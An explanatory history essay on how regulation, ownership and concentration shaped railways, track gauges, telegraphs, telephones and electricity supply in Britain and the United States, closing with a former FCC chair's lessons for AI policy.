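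Meanwhile, a wave of mergers around the turn of the century concentrated ownership, and by 1906 seven groups of investors controlled about two-thirds of American railway mileage. Congress restored price control that same year, though this should have become harder if concentration closes options. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set maximum rates when a customer complained, and the Mann–Elkins Act of 1910 allowed it to suspend proposed increases and revived the rule on short journeys. Structural remedies, which change who owns what, were also still possible. In 1904 the Supreme Court upheld the government's case for dissolving Northern Securities, a company that had brought two competing north-western railways under common control. The mergers and the higher rates that followed them had angered shippers and voters, and President Theodore Roosevelt made railway regulation a national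 cause.

One restriction imposed by the courts lasted longer. In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), the Supreme Court read the Constitution as guaranteeing railways a fair return on the value of their property, and companies used that principle to fight regulated prices in court for more than four decades. Congress was able to correct a narrow reading of its own statute in nine years, but it could not overrule a reading of the Constitution. This suggests that, in any industry, how long an option stays closed depends more on who has the final say over the rule than on how few firms there are.

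Restoring the commission's power over rates may also have done harm. The commission refused large rate increases as costs rose after 1910, and the historian Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* that this deprived the railways of investment and began their decline. *Back on Track* (1992), an article in the free-market magazine *Reason*, takes up his argument and points out that Congress substantially deregulated the railways only around 1980, after seven north-eastern companies had gone bankrupt, although car shortages, worn track and poor earnings had been visible for decades. Trucks and motorways took much of the railways' traffic in the same period, so regulation is not the whole explanation. Still, the price rules from 1906 outlasted the monopoly that had justified them, and the agency and customers that relied on them had little reason to give them up.

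### Track width

A train built for one gauge, the distance between the rails, cannot run on track of another. Where two gauges met, every passenger and parcel had to change trains. Compatibility therefore produces increasing returns, and gauge is close to a textbook case of an early choice shaping later ones.

George Stephenson set the rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart on the Liverpool and Manchester line of 1830, the first railway designed only for steam engines. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001) shows that he kept the width used on the coal lines near Newcastle where he had learned his trade, plus half an inch, rather than working out the best one. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the engineer of the Great Western Railway, thought a faster and steadier railway needed 7 feet, and he expected his lines west of London to form a separate system.

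Broad-gauge and narrow-gauge lines soon met at Gloucester. A royal commission reported in 1846, and The Spectator's *Uniformity of Gauge*, which printed the report that May, lists 1,901 miles of narrow gauge and 274 of broad at the time. The commissioners tested the proposed technical fixes, such as wheels that slid along their axles, and rejected them all. They thought that a break of gauge would hamper trade and could endanger the country if it had to rush troops to the coast. A Great Western witness disagreed, arguing that express trains existed only because companies with different gauges were competing, and that a uniform rule would do more harm than good.

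Converting the 274 miles of broad gauge would have been a small job by later standards, but Parliament did not order it. The Gauge Act of August 1846 (Irish Statute Book, *Railway Regulation (Gauge) Act, 1846*) set 4 feet 8½ inches for new passenger lines in Great Britain and 5 feet 3 inches in Ireland. It let existing broad-gauge lines continue and exempted any railway whose own Act specified a gauge. In the Commons debate that month (Hansard), one member complained that a bill meant to discourage the broad gauge would let it grow by 500 miles. The minister, Milner Gibson, agreed that uniformity was desirable but asked where the money would come from. The commissioners had said the decision would have been simpler if the public had owned the lines. Concentration played no part in Parliament's decision to stop short of conversion, which it made because it respected the companies' property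 and would not pay to change it.

The Great Western converted gradually from 1868, laying a third rail on busy routes so that trains of both gauges could run. It finished over a weekend in May 1892. According to Friends of the National Railway Museum's *The End of the Great Western Railway's Broad Gauge*, 4,200 men converted the last 171 miles, and the change cost about £800,000. Broad Gauge Society's *The GWR broad gauge conversion of May 20th & 21st 1892* gives 4,700 men and 177 miles. By then the company had built three-quarters of its passenger carriages for quick conversion. The forty-six-year delay after the Gauge Act burdened passengers and shippers but did not make conversion impossible.

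North America began with more variety and resolved it faster. In *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830–1890*, Puffert (2000) identifies nine regions with different prevailing gauges by the 1860s. Puffert measured the share of the continent's network that a train could reach, on average, without a break of gauge, which rose from 18 percent in 1860 to 42 percent in 1870 and 90 percent in 1890. Grain traffic from the Midwest to the coast was growing, so breaks of gauge cost more each year, and the companies had begun to merge and cooperate. The Pennsylvania Railroad leased three lines across Ohio in 1869 and narrowed them to fit its own. Concentrated ownership helped standardization because a merged company gained from compatibility at both ends of a route, while separate owners each had reason to wait for the other.

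Puffert also built a computer model to see how much chance mattered. The model builds 256 local railways in random order on a square grid. Each railway prefers one of two gauges but mostly copies its neighbours, and it can convert later if the gain exceeds the cost. In one run, 176 railways ended on the broad gauge and 80 on the narrow. Puffert then shifted the range of possible preferences by one ten-thousandth, which changed the choice of a single railway, and all 256 ended on the narrow gauge. The basic model leaves out foresight and deals between companies, and Puffert finds that adding deals often removes the variety in gauges.

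Legislators could have prevented much of the trouble. An unsigned article in the *American Rail-road Journal* in 1832 predicted endless transfers and delays and suggested that two or three states fix a width by law, but none did. Early laws were not reliably better than none, however, because governments could choose badly and the effects lasted for years. Canadian legislators, having learned from Britain's troubles, imposed a standard of 5 feet 6 inches in 1851. It cut Canada off from most of the US network, and Canada's main railways had abandoned it by the middle of the 1870s. North Carolina banned the gauge used in the surrounding South to keep trade flowing to its own ports. Spain and Russia chose broad gauges because their engineers thought these more advanced, and both countries still have them. When Puffert wrote, converting Spain's network would have cost an estimated 5 billion dollars.

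Australia is the clearest example of a choice becoming more expensive to change with delay. In the early 1850s the colony of New South Wales persuaded its neighbours to adopt a gauge of 5 feet 3 inches, then changed engineers and switched to the standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. Puffert reports that fixing the mismatch would have cost £15,000 to £20,000 in 1853, £2.4 million in 1897 and £12.1 million in 1913, a rise of 11 or 12 percent a year. The cost rose because of the track already laid, and the work was delayed because separate governments owned the railways and spent decades arguing about how to divide the bill. New standard-gauge lines linked the state capitals only between 1957 and 1982.

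### The weekend the American South changed gauge

By 1885 the South was the last large American region still using a different track gauge, 5 feet. Between 31 May and 1 June 1886 its railways stopped their trains, and crews moved one rail inwards by 3 inches along 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge, 4 feet 9 inches, was close enough to the national standard for the same trains to run on both. The share of southern track compatible with the rest of the country rose from 29 percent in 1885 to 92 percent in 1887. According to Puffert, conversion cost roughly 150 dollars a mile for track and equipment, because workers could move the rails by pulling spikes out of the wooden ties.

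The railways that agreed to this were members of the southern cartel. Gross used the cartel's records to measure the effect of the change, comparing freight on 52 routes from northern ports to southern cities between the 1883–84 and 1889–90 business years. He compared railways with steamships, which bypassed the break of gauge, and shorter routes with longer ones, where the fixed cost of changing trains mattered less. The railways' share of freight rose from 40 to 56 percent on the shorter routes but barely changed on the longer ones. On the shortest route, about 500 miles, the estimates imply a 50 percent increase in rail freight and a 30 percent drop in steamship freight.

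Total freight did not grow, and because the cartel had kept its rates fixed, customers got faster service but not lower prices. Investors saw that the railways were keeping the gains. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville and Nashville, the South's largest railway, had risen by 17 percentage points more than the overall market's movement would predict.

Gross argues that the cartel helped to make the conversion possible. A railway that converted alone would only have moved the break in gauge down the line, so the companies needed a way to coordinate. If they had competed on price, they would have passed the savings on to customers and been unable to recover the cost. In Gross's model, competing companies would not have converted together, but he concedes that they might have done so later and more slowly. The Illinois Central and the Mobile and Ohio, which did not belong to the cartel,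 had already converted on their own. The study covers only routes that the cartel monitored and only the four years after the change, which may be too short for new trade to appear.

A government that wants a common technical standard can find a concentrated industry easier to work with than a scattered one. But the same firms can then keep the benefits, and a standard does not control their prices.

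### Safety after disasters

Railway safety rules came later than the technology that made them possible, and people died because of the delay. Britain had railway inspectors from 1840, who could investigate accidents and give advice but could not order most changes. From the 1850s they urged companies to adopt the block system, which keeps a second train out of a stretch of track until the first has left it, and the interlocking of points and signals, which prevents a signalman from setting them in conflict. In the 1870s they also urged companies to adopt continuous brakes, which are controlled from the engine and work on every carriage. By 1877 the Board of Trade, the ministry they served, was asking for brakes that applied automatically if a train came apart.

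On 12 June 1889 an excursion train carrying hundreds of children and their families stalled on a hill near Armagh in Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages to take the train up in two parts. The vacuum brake did not work on carriages separated from the engine, and the handbrake at the rear could not hold them. They rolled back down the hill into the next train, and about 80 people died. Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act about eleven weeks later. The Act let the Board of Trade require all three of the inspectors' measures on passenger lines.

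Companies had resisted compulsion for decades, but the equipment already in use did not make the law impossible. Most large companies had fitted much of the required equipment, partly because inspectors published the names of those that had not, so by 1889 a law had fewer opponents than it would have had in 1870. Inspectors also learned from the early delay. If Parliament had required continuous brakes in the early 1870s, it might well have approved the simple vacuum type that failed at Armagh. But by 1877 the ministry knew what it wanted, and the next twelve years of delay produced no useful knowledge and left passengers at risk.

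American railway workers waited even longer for safety measures. To join two freight cars, a brakeman stood between them and guided an iron link by hand as they came together, and hundreds of men died or lost fingers and hands every year. George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869, and Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler in 1873. Railway companies were slow to fit either to freight cars, largely because they constantly exchanged cars, so a company that paid for new couplers gained little until others had them too.

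Choosing a standard coupler posed the same coordination problem as gauge, except that the people at risk did not make the decision. The car builders' association settled on a standard based on Janney's design only in the late 1880s. Congress made automatic couplers and air brakes compulsory with the Safety Appliance Act of March 1893, when the country had about a million freight cars. It gave the companies until 1898 to comply, and the Interstate Commerce Commission then extended the deadline to August 1900.

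## Telegraph and telephone

The electric telegraph was in commercial use in Britain from the late 1830s, and Samuel Morse built the first American line in the 1840s with a grant from Congress. Private companies then built most of the network in both countries. Between 1866 and 1870 both legislatures provided for a public takeover, but only Britain carried it out. The two countries also adopted different telephone policies, and both changed them in 1984.

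### Britain buys its telegraphs

In 1865 Britain's telegraph companies stopped undercutting each other and agreed on common prices. Merchants, led by the Edinburgh Chamber of Commerce, began campaigning for the Post Office to take over the telegraphs. Newspapers joined them because the companies controlled the supply of news as well as the wires that carried it. According to *The British State Telegraphs* (Meyer, 1907), a history hostile to state ownership, both political parties committed themselves to the purchase before anyone had examined the case closely. Benjamin Disraeli's government introduced a bill in April 1868 and wanted it passed before that year's general election.

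The haste weakened the government's bargaining position. It first offered the companies the £2.3 million they had invested, plus whatever an arbitrator allowed for future profits. They refused, citing the railway purchase clause of 1844, and settled for 20 times their latest annual profits. About 25 to 30 interests had petitioned against the bill, and the government reached agreements with nearly all of them, so the parliamentary committee heard almost no hostile witnesses. Frank Scudamore, the Post Office official in charge, admitted to the committee that he had not known the terms of the companies' contracts with the railways when the Commons first debated the bill. Most of the wires ran along railway land on leases with an average of 23.7 years left, and the railways expected payment for giving up their rights.

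Scudamore first estimated the price at £2.4 million. In July 1868 the Chancellor told the Commons that £6 million was the "outside figure" (Hansard). By 1876 Parliament had authorised £9.7 million, and one MP expected the total to reach £11 million (Hansard's *Post Office the Postal Telegraph*). The first estimate is not directly comparable with the later sums, because it covered only the companies' lines and allowed nothing for goodwill. But the companies alone received about £5.8 million. By Meyer's estimate, the railways received £2 million or more, against a forecast of £700,000, and extending the network cost £1.7 million, against a forecast of at most £300,000.

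Scudamore had argued that waiting would be even more expensive. The companies' profits were growing by about 10 percent a year, so if the state waited four years and paid only 16 times profits, the price would still be 17 percent higher (16 × 1.1⁴ is 23.4 times current profits, compared with 20). The state would also miss four years of profits. The arithmetic was sound if profits kept growing under the Post Office, but they did not. Scudamore expected running costs to take 51 to 56 percent of revenue, but they averaged more than 92 percent.

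The public got a much better service. The Post Office charged one shilling for twenty words to anywhere in the country and planned to double the number of places served (Hansard). Traffic rose from about 6.5 million messages in 1869 to 26.5 million in 1879–80. The service lost money, but Meyer does not blame the purchase price. The service was covering its interest by 1880–81, but the Commons then overrode ministers and almost halved the tariff, and later raised wages under pressure from the staff unions. In the early 1950s a minister put the total net loss since nationalisation at £78 million and the last surplus in 1871 (Hansard's *Telegraph Service Finances*).

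### The American purchase right

The United States could have had a public telegraph from the start. Samuel Morse spent almost a decade trying to sell his patent rights to Congress, with support from his main backers, several leading newspapers and Henry Clay, the Whig candidate for president in 1844 (Invention & Technology's *The Selling of Samuel Morse*). When Congress declined, his agent sold licences region by region. By 1851 there were 75 telegraph companies, and a message from Boston to St. Louis could pass over five companies' lines, with none of them taking responsibility if it arrived garbled. Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry* attributes the mergers that followed partly to such problems and partly to the pursuit of market power. Western Union absorbed its last two large competitors in 1866 and held more than 90 percent of the market.

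That same July, Congress gave telegraph companies the right to build along post roads and across public land. In return, the government could buy all their lines after five years at a price set by five appraisers (U.S. Reports). The government's right to buy was still in the federal statutes years later (*Title 65 Telegraphs*), but no administration used it. In almost every session, members of Congress introduced bills to regulate the industry or create a public competitor, and Western Union's lobbyists blocked nearly all of them. As with Britain's 1844 railway clause, a future legislature still had to find a majority and the money to buy the lines.

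Western Union's average charge still fell from $1.09 in 1867 to 30 cents in 1900, although 30 to 40 percent of its revenue was profit. But it carried only about 0.8 messages per American in 1900, while the British Post Office carried about 2.2 per person in 1902–03, at a loss.

Two scholars have explained why the countries diverged, and both put politics ahead of technology. The sociologist Paul Starr published *The Creation of the Media*, a history of American communications, in 2004. According to Weiser's review of the same title, Starr argues that governments shaped each industry through early "constitutive choices" about ownership, patents and access. Starr told WNYC Studios that Europeans treated the telegraph as a military technology, while Americans treated it as a commercial one. The United States had no antitrust law when Western Union became its first national monopoly. The military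 explanation suits France better than Britain, where companies ran the telegraph for over twenty years and merchants and editors led the campaign for the state to buy it. Starr's account of the press is more helpful for Britain. Western Union was in partnership with the Associated Press, a news agency controlled by a small number of papers, while the British companies had made enemies of the newspapers.

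Richard John's *Network Nation* (2010) puts more weight on the rules under which companies competed. In *The Richard John Interview* (Press 2011), John described state laws, modelled on a New York act of 1848, that encouraged many telegraph companies to enter the market. Managers under constant threat from rivals served business customers and had little interest in anyone else. The laws also unintentionally helped the financier Jay Gould, who called himself an opponent of monopoly, to assemble a rival network from new and merged lines, which he used to win control of Western Union in 1881. If John is right, an early measure against concentration helped to produce a monopoly. Economists then began to describe the telegraph as a natural monopoly, and one of them, Richard Ely, did so to argue for federal control.

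### Bell and the independents

The American telephone began as a patent monopoly. From 1879 to 1893 the Bell company alone set prices and decided where to offer service, and it concentrated on city business districts. Its two basic patents expired in March 1893 and January 1894 (Mises Wire), and thousands of independent companies and farmers' cooperatives entered the market. Gabel, in *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920*, reports that the number of telephones was growing by about 6 percent a year before the patents expired and by 48 percent in 1899. In 1907 the independents had 3.0 million telephones and Bell had 3.1 million. Bell's average revenue per telephone fell from $88 in 1895 to $43 in 1907.

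Theodore Vail, Bell's president, argued that competition had not caused the lower prices, because they had fallen about as much in towns where Bell had no rival. Gabel replies that Bell did not hold down its prices when its patents protected it from competition everywhere. A company may also cut prices in a town without a competitor to keep one from entering.

The two competing telephone systems did not connect with each other, so a shop that wanted to reach everyone in town needed two telephones. In 1902, 451 of the 1,002 larger towns with telephones had competing companies. Mueller (1997) argues in *Universal Service* that this separation made the network grow faster, since each side raced to sign up places the other had not reached. When Vail adopted the slogan "universal service" in 1907, he meant a single system in which everyone could call everyone else, and he used the slogan to argue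 for a regulated monopoly.

That year bankers led by J. P. Morgan and George Baker took control of the Bell system's parent, AT&T, and Vail began buying competitors instead of trying to outbuild them. Wu's *The Love of Monopoly* gives three explanations for what followed. Bell's admirers say one network was more efficient. Its critics say Morgan cut off the independents' capital while Vail set prices too low for them to survive. John blames the independents' own mistakes, above all in Chicago, the only large city they seriously contested. The company challenging Bell there was badly run and eventually offered not to compete.

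The independents also lacked a national long-distance network. Many big-city customers came to prefer a single company because they wanted to reach everyone and feared that competition would raise rates. According to John, telephone users who liked their service often became the dominant company's strongest political allies against newcomers. Economic models of technology adoption leave out this kind of increasing returns, in which a company gains political support as it gains subscribers.

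### The Kingsbury Commitment and the year of public operation

AT&T bought a controlling 30 percent of Western Union in 1909. The Justice Department's breakup of Standard Oil in 1911, under the Sherman Act of 1890, made its threats against AT&T credible. Independent telephone companies and Western Union's smaller rival, Postal Telegraph, were also lobbying for regulation. In December 1913 an AT&T vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, promised the Attorney General in a letter that AT&T would sell its Western Union shares, stop buying competing telephone companies and let independents connect to its long-distance lines. This letter, the Kingsbury Commitment, headed off a lawsuit. It did not require competing exchanges in the same town to connect.

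Albert Burleson, Woodrow Wilson's postmaster general, wanted public ownership. In 1918 Wilson put the telephone and telegraph companies under the Post Office, officially for the war, and many people expected the arrangement to be permanent. Wu reports that the public widely supported it at first. Burleson then raised local and long-distance rates, and telephone workers went on strike. Unions, consumers and Republicans turned against the experiment, and in 1919 Wilson returned the companies to their owners.

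Public ownership nearly happened, since the government was already running the network. No later administration came as close, so the option seems to have closed permanently within a year. It closed because the Post Office ran the network badly in wartime, not because the industry was concentrated. A nearly unified network is easier to take over than thousands of small ones. When a government adopts a measure before it is ready to carry it out, it can discredit that measure for decades.

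In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if federal regulators approved them. AT&T bought 157,337 telephone stations from independents that year and sold them 43,960 (History of Computer Communications). By 1922 it controlled about four-fifths of the country's telephone business (King (1922), in *Telephones*).

### Britain's expiring licences

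In Britain, the government's purchase of the telegraphs determined who would control the telephone. Parliament had given the Post Office a legal monopoly of telegraphy in 1869, and in 1880 a court ruled that a telephone counted as a telegraph. The Post Office licensed private companies to operate until the end of 1911. By 1889 the National Telephone Company had absorbed its main rivals. After complaints about its service, the government announced in 1892 that it would buy the company's long-distance lines (*A History of the British Post Office (BPO)*).

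The Post Office took over nearly all of the rest of Britain's telephone system on 1 January 1912, when the National Telephone Company's licence expired. The company claimed about £21 million but received £12.5 million, because a 1905 agreement limited the payment to the value of its equipment. The telegraph owners had also been paid for goodwill.

The three purchase arrangements differed in what happened if politicians did nothing. Under the British railway clause of 1844 and the American telegraph clause of 1866, the companies kept operating. Under the telephone licence, the company lost its right to operate, so it had to bargain, and the government had a fixed date by which to decide. But a company has less reason to invest as the end of its licence approaches. Britain had well under a million telephones in 1912, while the United States had almost nine million.

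### How the Bell monopoly reopened

The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to regulate interstate telephone service. Mueller disputes the common belief that the Act aimed to put a telephone in every home, and traces that idea to later arguments defending the monopoly. The commission soon investigated AT&T, and in 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate the company from Western Electric, its equipment manufacturer. The Defense Department objected because Bell was doing military work. The 1956 consent decree, a court-approved settlement, let AT&T keep Western Electric but confined it to regulated communications and required it to license its patents. Economists later measured the decree's effects on outside inventors.

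The next openings came when regulators and judges applied existing law. AT&T's terms of service banned customers from attaching other companies' devices to its network. Thomas Carter sold about 3,500 units of the Carterfone, which connected two-way radios to the telephone system, before challenging the ban. In 1968 the FCC struck down the ban as unreasonable under the 1934 Act. In August 1969 the FCC also approved a 1963 application from MCI, a small company, to offer private lines between Chicago and St. Louis by microwave radio, over the opposition of AT&T and Western Union. When MCI later offered ordinary long-distance calls, the FCC tried to stop it, but a federal appeals court ruled for MCI in 1977.

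The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, when the company had far greater resources than in 1913. By the end of 1983 its $150 billion in assets exceeded those of General Motors, Ford, General Electric, IBM, Xerox and Coca-Cola combined (American Heritage). AT&T agreed to a break-up in 1982, and on 1 January 1984 it gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional firms. It kept long-distance service, equipment manufacturing and most of its research laboratories, and the government released it from the 1956 limits on its business.

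Britain reversed its own choice in the same year, after 72 years of public ownership. Margaret Thatcher's government separated British Telecom from the Post Office in October 1981 (GBPS's *Inland Telegram Rates 1870-1982*) and licensed one competitor, Mercury, in 1982. In November 1984 it sold just over half of British Telecom for about £3.9 billion, without breaking it up.

### Did Kingsbury close the door?

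The Kingsbury Commitment was not the main reason telephone competition closed off for half a century, though critics who blame it are roughly right about the timing. The independents had already lost in Chicago, and the letter's promise not to buy competitors slowed consolidation until officials relaxed it in 1917 and Congress removed most of its force in 1921. The letter did weaken competition less directly, if Mueller is right about why the two systems grew so fast. Once independents could offer Bell's long-distance lines, they had less reason to build their own.

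| Step | Time since dominance | Who pushed | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US telegraph purchase right, 1866 | Under a year | Congress | None | Never used |
| British telegraph purchase, 1870 | 5 years after the price agreement | Merchants, newspapers, Post Office | £9.7 million by 1876 | Four times the traffic in ten years, at a loss |
| British telephone purchase, 1912 | 23 years | Post Office, dissatisfied users | £12.5 million | One national system, reversed in 1984 |
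| Kingsbury Commitment, 1913 | Bell still consolidating | Justice Department, rivals | AT&T's Western Union shares | Long-distance access for independents |
| US public operation, 1918–19 | Bell still consolidating | Burleson, Wilson | Higher rates, a strike | Public ownership discredited |
| Consent decree, 1956 | 35 years after 1921 | Justice Department | 7 years in court | Patent licences, limits on AT&T's business |
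| Carterfone, 1968 | 47 years | An inventor, the FCC | Years of litigation | Competition in equipment |
| MCI's licence, 1969 | 48 years | MCI, business users | 6 years of hearings | Competition in long distance |
| Break-up, 1984 | 63 years | Justice Department, MCI | 7 years to a settlement | Seven regional companies |

The options closed at different times and for different reasons. The government could have tried a structural remedy at any time after 1921, but in 1956 it chose a milder settlement. Competition in long distance was impractical until microwave radio let a newcomer build a route without laying cable. Local service stayed mostly closed to competition the longest, until 1996, because state regulators protected the local companies and nobody could cheaply build a second set of wires.

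A customer who wanted a different telephone company in 1930 had to wait about forty years, so for most practical purposes that option was closed. But the monopoly cost customers less than the long wait suggests. By Nonnenmacher's figures, the price of a three-minute daytime call from New York to Chicago fell from $4.65 in 1919 to $1.05 in 1970, before MCI opened its line. John notes, however, that by the 1970s users wanted cheaper long distance than Bell provided.

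The powers that worked required neither a new vote in Congress nor money to buy the network. The Justice Department could sue under a law from 1890, and the FCC could reinterpret one from 1934. Gradualists call this conversion, and it depended on Congress having passed general laws long before anyone knew how they would be used.

### The 1996 Act

Congress rewrote the 1934 rules in February 1996, as telephone, cable and broadcasting were all moving to digital technology. The Telecommunications Act required local telephone companies to connect with competitors and lease them parts of their networks. In exchange, the regional companies could enter long distance once they had opened their own local markets to competitors. Within ten years mergers had undone much of the break-up. One of the seven, SBC, bought two of the others, then bought AT&T and took its name, and then bought a third regional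 company. Another, Bell Atlantic, became Verizon and bought MCI.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, draws lessons for AI from this history in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026). He thinks legislating during a technical change is necessary but risky, because lawmakers "define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". The 1996 Act did not address the emerging internet. Wheeler credits Congress with regulating market power instead of predicting technology, and with having an expert agency find chokepoints, but he concedes that "scale won". For AI, he proposes that an independent agency first require fair access to essential inputs such as computing power and models, and then oversee safety, civil rights and consumer protection. He argues that this oversight is impossible without access, because nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test.

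That argument combines two kinds of access. An inspector needs to examine a model, and a competitor needs to buy the use of it on fair terms. A government can require either without the other. For example, Britain's railway inspectors investigated accidents from 1840, although railway companies had no general duty to share their track with rivals.

Others read the Act differently. *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) credits it with opening almost all communications markets to competition, some after nearly a century of protected monopoly. *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30, Part 2* (R Street Institute, 2026) argues that its ambiguity left the FCC too much room to regulate. *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, given to the Senate in July 2026, calls the lessons of telecoms history "far from perfect analogs" for AI, though still useful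 precedents.

The Carterfone ruling supports Wheeler's preference for general rules about conduct, since the 1934 Act's ban on unreasonable practices covered a device its drafters never imagined. The 1996 Act's detailed rules on leasing telephone lines kept the FCC and the companies in court for eight years, while customers moved to mobile phones and cable. But broad wording gives more power to judges as well as regulators, and in 1897 the Supreme Court used it to take away the railway commission's control of rates.

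## Electricity

Companies began selling electric light to the public around 1880. A power station is expensive to build and earns nothing while it stands idle, so its owner gains by adding customers who use electricity at different hours, such as factories by day and homes in the evening. Large systems could therefore usually supply power more cheaply than small ones. Parliament regulated British electricity supply in 1882, when hardly anyone had it, and reorganised the industry from 1926. In the United States, Congress waited until 1935, when a few groups controlled most private power companies, and then broke up those groups.

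### Chicago, Berlin and London

The historian Thomas Hughes compared three cities in *Networks of Power* (1983), which follows electricity from the small lighting plants of the 1880s to the regional systems of the 1920s. Chicago had a single system supplied by a few large stations, Berlin also relied on a few large stations, and London had dozens of small ones. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), Hughes counts 65 electricity suppliers in greater London early in the twentieth century, with 49 types of supply system and ten frequencies. The frequency is the number of cycles an alternating current completes each second, and a motor built for one frequency runs at the wrong speed on another. Londoners might use three different kinds of electricity to make toast, light an office and read at home, and they paid high prices for electricity and used little of it.

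Hughes blamed politics rather than engineering for the limits on Britain's electricity networks. British physics was strong, the universities taught electrical engineering as well as American and German universities did, and experts admired the design of London's small stations. But Parliament had given local authorities control of supply, and a council could not regulate or buy a system that extended into the next district. Britain's electrical engineers complained that "arbitrary boundaries, mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin" limited their networks. In Berlin, by contrast, the city and a private company made an agreement. In *What's Old Is New Again*, a review of Hughes's book, Sourgens describes how politicians supported the company while it extended its services, until the First World War broke the arrangement and the city bought the company out.

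The three cities differed in much besides their politics, so comparing them cannot settle how much politics mattered. But the comparison does show that the same technology, available at the same time, could lead to either a concentrated industry or a scattered one.

Hughes also introduced the idea of technological momentum, the inertia that a large technical system gains as people and organisations commit to it. Engineers learn its methods, manufacturers build factories for its parts and banks lend against its plant, so all of them have reason to keep it growing in the same direction. Arthur's model of competing technologies covers only buyers, while Hughes includes the professions, schools and public agencies that depend on a system. Momentum made other paths harder to reach, but Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) stresses that Hughes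 did not think it determined the outcome.

Engineers sometimes found a way around early investments in one technology. Edison's early networks used direct current, which was hard to send far. Alternating current travelled better, but many cities had already paid for direct-current equipment. According to Sourgens, Hughes found that neither system won outright. Engineers built systems that generated alternating current and fed the existing direct-current networks, so the cities did not have to scrap them.

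### The Electric Lighting Act of 1882

British legislators acted early because they remembered gas, which private companies had sold at monopoly prices for decades. In 1879 a parliamentary committee advised that any private monopoly of electric lighting should last only long enough to repay its investors. After that, the local authority should be able to buy the plant "on easy terms" (Hansard). One MP had recommended a 15-year term to a later committee, arguing that lighting was still experimental and would need little capital. By the Commons debate of August 1882, he had received new information and no longer thought 15 years enough (Hansard).

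The Act that passed that month gave a company 21 years, after which the local authority could buy it for the second-hand value of its equipment, paying nothing for its profits. Councils could also obstruct a company's application without having to provide electricity themselves. Parliament amended the Act in 1888, extending the term to 42 years and making it harder for councils to obstruct applications.

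A hypothetical calculation shows why investors disliked the 21-year limit. Suppose they want a 5 percent return and expect the council to pay a fifth of what the plant cost. A plant built in the first year must earn about 7.2 percent of its cost each year, compared with 5.6 percent if the company has 42 years. An extension built in year 15 has only six years to pay for itself and must earn almost 17 percent. The rule therefore discouraged expansion more than initial construction, and expansion was how companies could have made electricity cheaper.

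In *The False Start*, Kennedy and Delargy (2025) tested the usual criticism of the Act by adding up the money British electrical companies raised each year.

| Year | Money raised (£ thousand) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1881 | 150 | |
| 1882 | 2,157 | Act passed in August; share prices collapsed later in the year |
| 1883 | 171 | |
| 1884 | 192 | Companies asked the government for a 42-year term |
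| 1885 | 152 | |
| 1886 | 91 | |
| 1887 | 635 | Investors expected an amendment |
| 1888 | 745 | Act amended in August |

The timing of the recovery suggests that the Act had held back electricity supply. About £561,000 of the money raised in 1887 went to new supply companies, the kind that the Act restricted, and some of their founders had been waiting for better terms. In 1884, two years after the Act passed, nobody was supplying electricity under it.

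The timing of the collapse is more ambiguous, because the industry's leading company ruined itself in the same months. Anglo-American Brush held the rights to a successful American street-lighting system, and the company and its licensees accounted for about half of the money raised in 1882. That August its directors paid out the licence money as a special dividend and awarded themselves bonuses. In December they revealed undisclosed bank loans and demanded more cash from shareholders. The shares crashed, and investors avoided the whole industry for years. Sir William Siemens, who had been developing electric railways and power stations in Britain, died in November 1883, and his brother moved that work to Berlin.

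Determined companies could also avoid the Act. Councils controlled the streets, so the Liverpool Electric Supply Company ran its cables over the roofs. It grew steadily, and in 1896 the city paid £405,000 for it. Kennedy and Delargy calculate that investors earned an average return of 11.1 percent a year from 17 companies that local authorities bought before the First World War. Only one of these sales was compulsory. They conclude that investors' fears of municipal purchase were misguided.

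That evidence is weaker than it looks. Twelve of the 17 companies were founded after Parliament had relaxed the terms, so their returns are little help in judging the 21-year rule. The average also leaves out companies that the rule deterred people from founding. The crash probably explains most of the fall in 1883, and the Act probably slowed the recovery.

Kennedy and Delargy think the Act did more lasting harm by assuming that local authorities would run electricity supply. American and German law left the matter to individual cities, which could try different approaches and copy the best, while Britain applied one approach everywhere before anyone knew what a good system looked like. Newcastle was the main exception, because related families with municipal and industrial interests there cooperated on a regional system. Parliament corrected the purchase term in six years. By then the Act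 had set councils on the way to owning power stations, which later gave them revenue and jobs to protect. Small municipal systems survived for another sixty years.

### The national grid

The First World War exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Coal prices more than doubled, and munitions factories gave up their own generators and asked for public supply, which small stations could not provide efficiently. Official reports in 1918 and 1919 recommended a national network. Parliament instead passed the Electricity (Supply) Act of 1919, which set up commissioners who could only persuade suppliers to cooperate. Works in Progress' *How the world's first electric grid was built* reports that companies would not work with competitors, and councils would not send jobs and revenue to their neighbours.

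In 1925 a government inquiry under the industrialist Lord Weir found that no more than about 50 of Britain's 438 public power stations were of suitable size and efficiency. The Electricity (Supply) Act of 1926 created a Central Electricity Board to build a national network of high-voltage lines, choose the best stations and direct their output. Some Conservative MPs fought the bill, although their own party was in government. The industry was also divided. Bloomfield (2024) reports in *London Electricity Hub of Britain* that the MP George Balfour, who ran one of the largest groups of electricity companies, opposed the bill, while Sir Philip Dawson, an MP and consulting engineer, supported it.

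Opponents lost less under the Act than they would have under public purchase, because companies and councils kept their stations and their local wires. The Board bought the whole output of each selected station and sold back what the owner needed for its own customers. Construction began in 1928, and workers put up the last tower of the main system in September 1933, after building about 4,000 miles of line. The cost was roughly £27 million, according to a 1934 account in Grace's Guide's *Central Electricity Board*.

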